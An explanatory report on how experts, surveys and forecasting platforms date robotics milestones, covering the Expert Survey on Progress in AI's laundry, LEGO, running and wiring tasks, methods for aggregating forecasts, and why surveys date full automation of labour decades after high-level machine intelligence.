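# Forecasts of Robotics Milestones by Experts, Surveys and Forecasting Platforms

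## What robotics forecasts predict and how they are made

Robotics forecasts are dated predictions about what robots will be able to do, when people will be able to buy them and how widely people will use them. Researchers make these forecasts in surveys, amateur and professional forecasters make them on websites that score their accuracy, and governments and company heads make them in national plans and product launches. The events range from single chores, such as folding a shirt, to the automation of every manual job. Two people can give dates for "laundry robots" that are twenty years apart without disagreeing, if one means robots in a laboratory and the other means robots in ordinary homes.

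*The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (Stanford University, 2026) defines a robot as a machine that senses itself or its surroundings and has physical effects on the world. This includes self-driving cars, drones and mechanical arms. A humanoid is a robot that mimics human form and motion. Most of the milestones that forecasters argue about depend on manipulation, which means grasping, moving and altering objects with a robot hand or gripper. Manipulation is harder than navigation. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, a review of robot abilities for the research group Epoch AI, point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. They found that robots were delivering food and surveying the seabed commercially, but most robotic handling and assembly was still done only in labs.

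### How robots learn to handle things

Many newer robots run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in pictures from the robot's cameras and an instruction in ordinary words. The AI company Anthropic says the network turns these directly into movements of the robot's arm. In practice, the output is a string of numbers that sets the next short motion of the joints and gripper. The robot makes that motion, takes new pictures and starts again.

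Engineers build a VLA in stages. They start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from a huge stock of images and text what a sleeve looks like and what "fold" means. They then train it on episodes, which are recordings of everything the robot saw and did during one task, from start to finish. Many episodes come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely, wholly or in part, while a computer records the movements. For a hard task, the engineers finish by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on recordings of that task alone.

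Other companies start from video generators or simulations, but they also bet that broad training first gives a better robot than training from scratch on each job. Rivière and Denain cite decent evidence for this from a Toyota Research Institute comparison that covered 1,800 real trials and 47,000 simulated ones. A model that was trained broadly and then fine-tuned matched or beat models trained on a single task on nearly every task.

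### Moravec's observation

Tasks that people find easy can be very hard for machines, and vice versa. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing, balancing and grabbing for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has refined those skills until people use them without noticing. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people do it slowly and with effort. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who later co-founded a maker of household cleaning robots, made a similar argument in a 1990 paper. Buteau, in *Lessons from Rodney Brooks*, quotes the paper's invitation to reflect on "the way in which earth-based biological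 evolution spent its time". Most of that time went into movement and sensing.

People probably expected physical skills to come last because a programmer could write down the rules of checkers but not how to pick up a sock. Machine learning removed the need to write rules, since a network can learn from examples, but robotics has too few examples. The internet holds an enormous written record of people's reasoning and almost no record of their hand movements. By Stanford University's figures, Meta trained its Llama language model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the largest robot datasets hold about a million episodes. The two units are not really comparable, because one episode contains a long run of images and movements, but the gap is still vast. Eric Vishria, an investor in the home-robot company Sunday, told SiliconANGLE (2025) that the field had "about one-millionth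 of the data we need".

Moravec's observation suggests a rough order in which robots will gain skills, but it doesn't predict dates. The order is only rough because the observation is based on how hard skills were to program by hand. If recordings of a physical task become easy to collect, the evolutionary age of the skill matters much less.

### One chore, three dates

A forecast date for laundry-folding robots might refer to when a lab could build one (feasibility), when a shop sells one (availability), or when most homes have one (adoption).

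The best-known definition of feasibility comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run several times. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 round, in which a task counted as feasible if any of the labs with the most resources could get it working within a year, whether or not that lab would choose to. This standard is generous because a task can count as feasible before anyone has built a system to do it or worked out what that system would cost.

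In February 2026, Rivière and Denain rated folding basic laundry items as "validated in lab", the middle step of a five-step scale from early research to production. Robots from the company Physical Intelligence succeeded 95% of the time on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, at a fifth of human speed or less. The company Sunday has since reported 99.1% success at folding laundry in places its robot had never seen. Folding plain towels is more advanced. *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) describes a machine from the French startup Gobano Robotics that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry with a 99.5% success rate and 68% of a human worker's throughput.

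With people on call to help it, a laundry robot can go on sale before any lab has built one that works unaided. In February 2026, Weave Robotics was shipping a stationary folding robot, Isaac 0, to customers in the San Francisco Bay Area for about $8,000. According to Jungco (2026), in *Weave's $8K Laundry Robot Still Needs Human Help*, it took 30 to 90 minutes to fold common garments, and remote staff stepped in when it got stuck. In July, the company opened preorders for a successor that also makes beds and tidies rooms, at $7,999 or $449 a month, according to PYMNTS's *Weave's $8,000 Robot Finally Folds Your Laundry* (2026).

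Adoption is much further off, and its date depends on prices, repairs, safety and demand. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks thinks people go badly wrong by assuming that adoption follows quickly. His example is the self-driving car. He heard a talk about one driving on a freeway outside Munich in 1987 and rode in a Google prototype in 2012. In 2026 Waymo, the leading American operator, had a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny fraction of the city's cars. Hardware sometimes spreads fast. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks admits that he did not foresee SpaceX going from 46 launches of its Falcon 9 rocket to 582 in eight years. But SpaceX launches its own rockets, so it did not need the millions of buyers that a household robot needs.

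Careful forecasters give each event its own date. Brooks predicts in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that a robot able to navigate almost any American home will be demonstrated in a lab no earlier than 2026, sold as an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and sold as an affordable one no earlier than 2035. Many forecasters give a single year without saying which event they mean.

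### Forecasts, targets and promises

A forecast is a statement of what someone considers likely. A target date is a goal, and the organisation that sets it may privately think it is unlikely to be met. A commercial promise is an offer to customers or investors, usually involving a product. "Robots in homes by 2030" could be any of these, and what the speaker has at stake depends on which one it is.

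Researchers who fill in a survey lose nothing by being wrong, because no one will come back in 2040 to check. They have no reason to distort their answers, but also little reason to think hard about them. Users of a forecasting website gain or lose points and rank depending on how accurate they are. A public forecaster such as Brooks, who promised in 2018 to review his predictions every January until 2050, risks his reputation, although he grades his own predictions.

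A target differs from a forecast because it can be useful even if it is missed. The organisers of RoboCup, a robot football competition, have long aimed for a robot team to beat the human world champions by 2050. This gives scattered research groups a common problem to work on, even if the robots lose, and it would be a mistake to read 2050 as the organisers' median guess.

A company that promises a robot by a certain date often knows more than any outsider, because it has seen the failed tests. It also has the strongest reason to name an early date, which helps it raise money and attract customers. SiliconANGLE reported that Sunday, which launched with $35 million in funding, announced in November 2025 that it would choose 50 households to receive its Memo robot in late 2026. The penalty for missing a date can be small. The Gadgeteer notes that Weave took a refundable $250 deposit on its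 new robot, so a disappointed customer gets the money back and Weave loses an order it had not yet filled. Commercial promises are easy to check, though, for example by finding out whether 50 households have received Memo.

### A probability for every year

A single year hides how unsure the forecaster is. Better forecasts spread the probability over many years, and this spread is a probability distribution. Suppose someone is asked when a robot will first fold a basket of mixed laundry as well as a person, and gives these (invented) answers:

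| By the end of | Chance that it has happened |
|---|---|
| 2028 | 10% |
| 2030 | 25% |
| 2034 | 50% |
| 2042 | 75% |
| 2060 | 90% |

The median year is 2034, which means the forecaster sees a 50% chance that the event happens by then. The lower quartile is 2030 and the upper quartile is 2042, so the forecaster also sees a 50% chance that it happens between those years. The upper quartile is twice as far from the median as the lower one. This asymmetry is common because a project can run decades late but can't be completed before today. The forecaster gives a 10% chance that the event happens after 2060 or never happens.

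This forecaster put the chance of the robot arriving by 2029 at between 10% and 25%, so an arrival that year would not by itself make the forecast wrong. Judging a forecaster requires many outcomes, enough to check whether events they rated at 25% happen about a quarter of the time.

Quartiles can also describe the spread of answers within a group, which causes confusion. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which 16 researchers estimated the chance that a machine would fold laundry within ten years. Their median answer was 55%, with quartiles of 27% and 90%. These quartiles are probabilities rather than years, and they show how much the researchers disagreed about the same ten-year period.

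### Surveys, platforms and markets

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when a machine would first be able to do each of 39 things. Each person answered four of these questions, which gave about 250 answers per question. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and supplied the years. The other half were given fixed horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and supplied the probabilities. The team fitted a gamma distribution, which starts at zero and can have a long right tail, to each person's three points, then averaged the curves into one aggregate forecast. If F₁(t) is the first person's probability that the event has happened by year t, the aggregate is F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n, and the median year is where F(t) reaches 50%. The spread of the aggregate reflects both each person's uncertainty and the disagreement between people. If two respondents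 are nearly sure of 2030 and a third is nearly sure of 2090, the aggregate median is about 2030 and the upper quartile about 2090. The framing of the question also has a large effect. When the team asked about machines that outdo people at every task, the forecast reached 50% after 17 years among respondents who supplied years, and after 34 among those who supplied probabilities. The team does not know which framing is more accurate, and weights them equally.

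Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit a forecast and revise it until the question closes. Users enter a probability for a yes-or-no question and draw a curve over the years for a date question. The site combines these into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. In the site's own example, two users at 80% and 60% produce a community prediction of 70%. It drops to 60% when a third user enters 20%, then to 50% when the user at 60% withdraws. Written resolution criteria settle the outcome. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, so a question about laundry robots should state whether remote help counts. After a question is resolved, the site scores the forecasters. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* explains why it would be a bad rule to make the score equal to the probability a user gave to what happened. Someone who believes 80% and enters 80% can expect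 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 points, but by entering 100% they can expect 0.8. Under a "proper" rule, users get the best expected score by entering the probability they believe. This works well for next year's events, but users forecasting the 2040s must wait many years for their scores.

A prediction market expresses a forecast as a price. Traders buy and sell shares that pay, say, one dollar if a robot passes some test by the end of 2030, and a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is 50% has a reason to buy, which pushes the price up. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold is best known for play money. To get a median year from a market, one compares questions with successive deadlines and finds the deadline at which the price passes 50 cents. The essay *Metaculus and medians* relays a complaint that on Metaculus "you can't size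 your bets", so an expert counts for no more than a random person talking nonsense. Giving each person one vote also keeps a single extreme forecast from moving the median much. A market lets confident people bet more, and they lose their stake if they are wrong. But it works poorly for the distant dates in many robotics questions, because a trader who spots a wrong price on a question about 2045 may have to leave the money there for nineteen years to collect.

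## Laundry, LEGO, running and wiring: physical tasks in surveys of AI researchers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the longest-running source of dated forecasts about particular physical tasks. AI Impacts ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 and kept nearly all the questions the same, so readers can check whether the predicted wait for a laundry robot has shortened. The respondents publish research on AI, much of it on machine learning, but few are likely to have built robots for tasks such as wiring a house.

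### Who answers the survey

For the 2023 wave, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from a year's papers at five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and in one journal (JMLR). They had working email addresses for 18,459 people, of whom 2,778 (15%) replied. The earlier waves, which covered only NeurIPS and ICML, drew 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace, who has led all four waves, argues that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. A review of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but surveys that go to more than 20,000 people can expect about 10%. Another large survey of AI researchers, from 2025, got 4%.

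It matters more whether the people who reply think differently from those who don't. The team wrote to each researcher individually, described the subject vaguely as "the future of AI progress", and offered everyone $50 after a pilot in which payment raised the response rate. Some bias remains. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, and people who took their first degree in Asia at 84% of it. Respondents educated in Asia also expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, about 11 years earlier than the others did. A representative sample might therefore have given somewhat earlier dates. Critics of the survey mostly worry that people who fear AI are keener to reply, which could distort the answers about human extinction but seems unlikely to distort those about LEGO.

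A bigger problem for the robot questions is that few people saw each one. The 2023 wave got about 250 answers per task, but the 2016 wave had 352 respondents for 32 tasks. If each of them answered four random tasks, as in 2023, only about 44 people gave a date for the laundry robot. AI Impacts rightly points out that random assignment keeps such a group unbiased and that, on average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it. But the median of 44 widely varying answers is still imprecise, so a shift of a year or two between the 2016 wave and a later one could easily be noise.

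### The wording of the four tasks

Four of the tasks clearly need a robot body. Laundry, LEGO and running date from the 2016 survey, which *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reported. The 2023 survey added wiring.

**Laundry.** The task is to fold laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". This standard is demanding because shop staff fold clothes all day and speed counts. The Physical Intelligence robots that folded T-shirts at a fifth of human speed or less would fail, however neatly they folded. But the wording doesn't restrict the hardware, so a purpose-built folding machine could qualify.

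The LEGO task requires a machine to build any LEGO set from its bricks and printed instructions, with "non-specialized robotics hardware". That rules out a machine built around the shape of a LEGO brick. The word "any" makes the task much harder, since it covers sets with thousands of parts, some of them tiny or flexible, and a robot that can build only 95% of sets doesn't meet the requirement.

**Running.** A two-legged robot must beat "the fastest human runners in a 5 kilometer race through city streets". The best men take about 13 minutes. The task tests legs, balance and batteries but involves no grasping, so success would be very weak evidence that a robot can handle a shirt. Running is the only one of the four tasks that compares the robot with the best people in the world.

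The wiring task is to "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home". The wording doesn't specify a speed, a cost or whether the work must pass an inspection. Because the home is new, the robot doesn't have to work around old cables. But the job requires many different actions in sequence, such as drilling through studs, pulling cable and fitting boxes, and errors accumulate. A robot that succeeds at each of ten steps 95% of the time completes all ten about 60% of the time.

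For all four tasks, ESPAI defines "feasible" to mean that a top lab could do it in less than a year. For software, this mostly requires that the lab has the computers and knows the method. For a robot, respondents also have to guess whether a year is enough to design a better hand or record enough training episodes. Respondents who assume the lab must buy an existing robot should give later dates than those who assume it can build one.

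The definition also makes the forecasts hard to check. A working robot proves that a task is feasible, but the lack of one may only mean that no lab has made the effort. That explanation is weak for laundry, which several companies are trying hard to automate, and much stronger for a 5 km race, which has little commercial value.

### From three answers to one curve

Turning each person's three probability-year pairs into one forecast takes two steps, illustrated here with two invented respondents, Ana and Ben, who both get the laundry task.

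Ana gets the fixed-probabilities format, so she gives a number of years for each probability set by the survey: 2 years for 10%, 5 years for 50% and 10 years for 90%. Ben gets the fixed-years format, so he gives a probability for each number of years set by the survey: 20% within 10 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years.

In the first step, a computer fits a gamma distribution to each person's answers. The height of this curve t years from now is proportional to t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ), where k controls its shape and θ stretches it along the time axis. The computer chooses the k and θ that minimize the sum of (stated probability − fitted probability)². For Ana, k is about 3 and θ about 1.9 years, and the fitted probabilities at her three dates are 9%, 50% and 90%, almost exactly what she answered. For Ben, k is about 1.9 and θ about 12.7 years, and the fitted probabilities are 21%,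 49% and 91%. These differ slightly from his answers because a curve with two adjustable numbers can't generally pass through three points.

In the second step, the computer averages the two probabilities at every year:

| Years after the survey | Ana | Ben | Aggregate forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 7% | 29% |
| 8.5 | 83% | 16% | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 21% | 55% |
| 20 | nearly 100% | 49% | 75% |
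| 50 | nearly 100% | 91% | 96% |

The aggregate median is about eight and a half years. Ana thinks the robot will probably have arrived by then, and Ben thinks it probably won't have. The aggregate is closer to Ana's median of 5 years than to Ben's of about 20 because Ana puts nearly all her probability in one decade, while Ben spreads his over half a century. Under this method, more confident forecasters pull the median further towards their own dates.

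Averaging the years people give is misleading because some answer "never", which Grace and colleagues enter as 100 million years. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) found that among people who gave a year by which HLMI would be 90% likely, the median answer was 50 years and the mean about 457,000 years. When the team averages probabilities instead, an answer of "never" counts as a probability of zero.

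The team also has to clean the answers first. Some people typed "2033" when they meant 10 years, which is easy to correct. Another 196 gave at least one set of probabilities that fell over time. The team removed those answers, because a milestone can't be less likely to have been reached by a later date than by an earlier one.

### Two formats, two dates

Ana and Ben might have disagreed less if they had received the same format. The fixed-years format has produced later forecasts in every wave. For HLMI in 2023, it gave 34 years, compared with 17 for the other format.

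Adamczewski gives an example from the question about when machines could fully take over the job of a retail salesperson. Among respondents asked for the probability that this would happen by 2043, the median answer was 50%. Among those asked for the year by which the probability would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier. Respondents were randomly assigned to one format or the other, so the two groups should hold much the same opinions, and the difference must come from how the question was asked.

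Asking people about 10, 20 and 50 years may suggest to them that half a century is a normal time to wait, while asking for the year with a 10% chance may push them to imagine an early breakthrough. The combined median for HLMI was 24 years, with the two formats weighted equally. If the same pattern holds for wiring, its published median of 17 years would combine medians of roughly 12 years in one format and 24 in the other. The calculation is rough, but it shows why a difference of three or four years between two of the tasks means little.

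### What changes under a different method

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the results depend on the team's choices. He found that the gamma curves fit some respondents' answers poorly. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it a 99.98% chance. The fitting rule counts this as an error of ten percentage points, although it moves the odds from 9 to 1 to about 5,000 to 1. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15% of the fits are extremely poor. He tried a rule that penalises such errors more heavily, and more flexible curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the aggregate forecast much, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

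The method of combining individual forecasts matters far more. Suppose three respondents give 5%, 5% and 80% for a milestone by a certain year. The mean is 30% and the median is 5%. Adamczewski compared the two methods on six milestones, including the jobs of truck driver and surgeon, and found each time that the median starts lower than the mean, because it ignores a minority who expect quick success, and finishes higher, because it later ignores a minority who expect failure. Early dates such as "10% by 2027" therefore depend heavily on a few confident people. He prefers the median for practical reasons, but has very little confidence that it is the better choice.

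He also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme opinions. If one person says 0.1% and another says 10%, the ordinary mean is about 5%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1%. The method doesn't work well on this survey because many people answered exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% can make the group's average zero.

Adamczewski's most useful recommendation is to show how much respondents disagree. Earlier charts had a narrow band around the aggregate curve, showing how precisely the survey measured the average. A casual reader could mistake this band for the range of expert opinion, but it shrinks as more people reply, even if they disagree as much as before. When Adamczewski pooled the questions on the automation of all tasks and all occupations, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. For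 the retail job, the middle half ranged from 30% to 90% by 2043. The same people probably don't agree closely about robots wiring houses either.

### The dates for the four tasks

The table gives the median wait from the time of each survey, with the calendar year in brackets.

| Task | 2016 wave | 2023 wave |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | about 6 years (2022) | 10 years or less (by 2033) |
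| Assemble any LEGO set | about 8 years (2024–25) | 10 years or less (by 2033) |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km | about 12 years (2028) | 10 years or less (by 2033) |
| Install the wiring in a new home | not asked | 17 years (2040) |

Respondents to the 2016 survey thought laundry was the easiest of the three physical tasks and running the hardest. That order is odd if Moravec was right that skills humans evolved long ago are hard for machines. Running is an ancient skill, but so is handling soft objects, and a shirt can crumple in many ways. Respondents may have been reacting to the standard of success, since a shop employee is easier to beat than an Olympic runner.

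The 2016 median forecast gave robots a 50% chance of folding laundry by 2022, but four years after that date a leading company's robots were still folding at a fifth of human speed. One miss on a 50% forecast proves little, because even a good forecaster should miss about half of such dates. Still, anyone who had planned around the 2016 median would have been too early.

In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, six tasks had a median forecast of more than ten years, and wiring was the only physical one. The median was 12 years both for working out the equations that govern a virtual world and for replicating a good machine-learning paper. The AI researchers surveyed expected only three tasks to take longer than wiring: writing such a paper from scratch (19 years), proving theorems fit for a top mathematics journal (22 years) and solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27 years).

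Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median dates for the 32 tasks that appeared in both, physical and cognitive combined, moved one year earlier on average. Of these, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later. The forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier over the same period. General excitement about AI after the release of ChatGPT evidently affected the HLMI forecast much more than the forecasts for specific tasks.

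The same caution applies to the 2024 wave, which AI Impacts reported in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. The "sooner" in the title is not enough reason to move the wiring date earlier, because in 2023 the overall forecast also moved earlier while forecasts for a third of the individual tasks moved later. The respondents answered in 2024, before anyone could order a laundry-folding robot from Weave, so even the newest ESPAI wave records what researchers thought two years ago.

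### The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues

In late 2019, between the first two ESPAI waves, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about some of the same milestones for *Forecasting AI Progress*. The researchers, including some who had answered the 2016 survey, expected the LEGO task sooner than the 2016 respondents had.

The forecast for laundry seems to have moved later instead. The 2016 wave put an even chance at 2022. In 2019, the 16 researchers' median answer was a 55% chance within ten years, which puts an even chance a little before 2029.

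The 2019 survey is better evidence that researchers disagreed about laundry than that they had become more pessimistic since 2016. The 16 researchers gave probabilities for a fixed horizon, a format that tends to produce later dates, whereas the 2016 median combined both formats. With so few people and such widely spread answers, replacing two or three of them could have moved the median a long way.

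### Machine-learning authors are not roboticists

None of the six publications that ESPAI draws on specialises in robotics. Robotics researchers publish in them, especially at AAAI and IJCAI, which cover a wider range of AI, but much of the field's work appears at its own conferences, such as ICRA and IROS. Because the survey assigns tasks at random, a specialist in language models may have to estimate when robots will be able to do an electrician's work.

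This matters because outsiders don't see many of the reasons robots fail. Someone who watches a video of a robot folding a towel sees one success, while someone who works with the robot has also seen the towels it dropped and knows how often the gripper needs repair. One would expect outsiders to give earlier dates, and the 2016 forecast for laundry fits that.

The objection is weaker than it was in 2016, though, because newer robots run on the kind of neural networks these respondents study. Whether a network trained on many tasks can handle an unfamiliar one depends at least as much on machine learning as on motors, and machine-learning researchers may be well placed to judge how fast that ability will improve. They know less about whether a cheap robot hand will last through a year of pulling cable, which matters more for wiring than for folding shirts.

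Roboticists would not necessarily forecast better. Grace and colleagues cite research in which specialists did poorly at predicting events in their own subjects, and they say their respondents are not known to be skilled at forecasting. Someone who has spent twenty years on a hard problem may also be too pessimistic about a new method.

AI experts' record on other questions doesn't show how to correct their robotics forecasts either. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of AI progress. AI experts had expected slower progress than occurred, though they were closer than the general public or superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). Moving every ESPAI date earlier to correct for this might suit software but could easily make the robotics forecasts worse,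 because the 2016 respondents' forecast for laundry was too early.

The obvious test is to compare the roboticists in the survey with everyone else, and the 2023 questionnaire included a question about which area of AI respondents had worked in longest. But again, too few people answered about each task. If one respondent in twenty were a roboticist, only about a dozen of the 250 answers on wiring would come from roboticists, with about six in each format. A useful comparison would need a separate sample from a robotics conference, with the same four tasks and two formats.

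## Why surveys date the automation of all jobs decades after that of all tasks

ESPAI also asks when machines will be able to do everything. In 2023, 1,714 people answered a version of this question about tasks and 774 answered one about jobs. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, yet the median date for jobs was 69 years later. There is only weak evidence that this gap reflects how far the researchers expect robots to lag behind software.

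### Two definitions of nearly the same event

The task version is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The job version is about full automation of labor (FAOL), when someone could build machines that meet the same standard in every occupation. Both versions include instructions to ignore cases where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

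A job is made up of tasks. An electrician, for example, reads plans, drills through studs, pulls cable, tests circuits and talks to the customer. Machines that can do every task can do all of these, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. It could arrive earlier, because "every task" also includes things that no employer pays for. If H(t) and F(t) are a forecaster's probabilities that HLMI and FAOL have happened by year t, consistency requires F(t) ≥ H(t) for every t.

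Deciding what to do next and fitting the pieces of a job together are also tasks, in the ordinary sense of the word. The essay *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, by a former AI Impacts employee, says that Katja Grace meant "task" to be general enough to cover a whole occupation.

### The dates in each wave

The medians have been in the wrong order every time:

| Wave | Median year for HLMI | Median year for FAOL | Gap |
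|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The median dates for the automation of all tasks and of all jobs both moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but they were still 69 years apart. Earlier dates in AI Impacts' report on the 2024 wave would therefore not by themselves show that the gap had closed.

The 10% dates are much closer together. For the 2016 wave, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 10% chance of HLMI within 9 years (2025) and of FAOL within 20 (2036). The 10% date for HLMI was 2029 in the 2022 wave. In the 2023 wave, it was 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL. The gap is only about a decade, but these early dates depend heavily on a few confident respondents.

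Typical respondents gave much later dates for FAOL than for HLMI, even for a 10% chance. In the raw 2023 answers listed by Adamczewski, people who supplied years gave a median of 5 years for a 10% chance of HLMI and 40 years for the same chance of FAOL. For a 50% chance, the medians were 20 years for HLMI and 70 for FAOL. Among people who supplied probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

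The gap was there before anyone fitted a curve, but the exact year 2116 depends on the fitting. About half of the FAOL group gave probabilities for dates no more than 50 years ahead, and their median probability for 50 years was just 10%. To estimate when these people would reach 50%, the team has to extend their curves far beyond their last answers. The curves also eventually rise to 100%, even for someone who thinks full automation is impossible. For 2080 and 2100, Adamczewski found one cluster of FAOL forecasts near 0% and another near 100%, so very few people held a view near the median.

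Most people who cite the survey leave FAOL out. Of the seven papers Adamczewski found that gave either date, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. AI Impacts admits in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) that its headline figure is biased in this way. To correct for this, Adamczewski pools the two sets of answers, which gives a median of 2073. Pooling makes sense only if both groups were picturing the same event.

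### Four jobs, and which of them need hands

Before the FAOL question, respondents dated the automation of four particular jobs. The 2016 medians were 2027 for truck driver, 2031 for retail salesperson and 2053 for surgeon. For the fourth job, AI researcher, the 2017 paper gives only separate figures by where respondents took their first degree. These are the median waits, in years from 2016:

| Job | Europe | North America | Asia |
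|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 13 | 11 | 10 |
| Retail salesperson | 19 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeon | 46 | 41 | 31 |
| AI researcher | 80 | 124 | 109 |
| All jobs (FAOL) | 131 | 169 | 104 |

Surgery requires the most manual skill of the four jobs. Shop staff stock shelves and fold clothes, and truck drivers mostly steer, although many also load and secure cargo. AI research is the only one that a computer could do without a body, yet respondents from all three regions expected it to be automated later than surgery. The gap was 34 years among respondents from Europe and 83 years among those from North America.

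Respondents educated in Asia put the automation of AI research five years after the automation of all jobs, which is impossible because AI research is a job. Curves that extend a century ahead are imprecise, so the five-year reversal may come from the fitting. Still, it gives little reason to think that respondents checked their answers for consistency.

All four dates moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Compared with 2016, however, Grace and colleagues found later dates for truck driver, retail salesperson and surgeon, and an earlier date for AI researcher. The former employee points out that the dates for surgeon and AI researcher both came after those for all 39 of the survey's tasks, which puts them after 2050.

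### Bodies in jobs but not in tasks

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may include physical work when they think about occupations but not when they think about tasks. They base this on test sessions in which people took the survey while talking aloud about what each question meant. The later journal version omits the suggestion.

The questionnaire may have encouraged this reading. According to the former employee, people in the HLMI group first dated four of the 39 tasks. Only four of the 39 clearly need a robot body, so if the draw was random, each person had about a 64% chance of seeing none of them (35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36). Most of the group would then have answered only questions about software before reaching one with "intelligence" in its name.

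But the difficulty of building robots doesn't explain the whole gap. For that, respondents would have to think robots need most of a century longer than software, yet they expected some skilled physical work to be automated before HLMI. In 2023 the median forecast for wiring a new home was 2040, seven years before HLMI. In 2016 the median for automating surgery was 2053, eight years before HLMI and 83 years before FAOL.

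Roboticists are the least likely to overlook physical tasks. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues cite a 2017 survey by Toby Walsh that asked a nearly identical question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The median answer among roboticists was 2065, only four years later than the 2061 median among AI experts. Either the roboticists also ignored physical tasks, or they included them and thought they would add very little time.

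The write-in answers are also hard to explain by hands alone. Just before the FAOL question, respondents named an existing job that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Grace and colleagues sorted the answers into the job families of O*NET, an American database of occupations:

| Job family | Answers |
|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical | 91 |
| Life, physical and social science | 77 |
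| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 56 |
| Management | 49 |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 39 |

O*NET has separate families for construction and for installation and repair, and neither reached the top five. If respondents had put FAOL in the next century because manual work is hard to automate, electricians and plumbers would probably have been common answers.

Some of the write-in answers involve physical skill, since the healthcare group includes surgeons and many scientists work at a laboratory bench. Computing jobs may also be overrepresented, because the respondents work in computing themselves and the survey had just mentioned AI researchers. But the most common answer is still a kind of work that needs no body, so the difficulty of automating physical work can explain at most part of the gap.

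### Slipping from feasibility to adoption

The term "full automation of labor" (FAOL) suggests a society in which nobody works, so a respondent who skims the instructions could easily give the date when employers will have replaced everyone, rather than the date when they could. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, also misreads the term, describing FAOL as requiring "not just capability but also economic deployment", although the survey instructions say to ignore adoption.

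If this explained the whole gap, respondents would expect employers to keep hiring people for about 70 years after machines could do the same work better and more cheaply. The blogger thezvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds it hard to believe that anyone expects this, especially since machines would be doing the AI research throughout that time. Brooks's history of self-driving cars shows that adoption can take decades, but for most of that history the cars could not drive as well as people, so it doesn't show what happens once a machine is both better and cheaper.

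Asked about particular jobs in 2016, respondents expected truck driving to be automated within about 11 years. This also counts against the explanation that the word "occupation" made people think about adoption, since that should have led them to give later dates for every job.

An older survey also got fairly early dates from a question about jobs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of 2040 to 2050 for machines that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. This standard is lower than ESPAI's, since it leaves out some professions and doesn't require the machine to be cheaper. Still, the result shows that a question about jobs doesn't always produce a date in the next century. Some respondents probably did think about adoption by mistake, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

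### Looking for the hardest job

The date for all jobs is the date for the last one, so it depends on whether the respondent has tried to think of a job that is hard to automate. The FAOL group had already estimated dates for surgeons and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for that too. Nobody asked the HLMI group to find the hardest task. Of the 39 tasks they might have seen, 33 had median forecasts of ten years or less, and a random draw of four would include none of the six slower ones about half the time.

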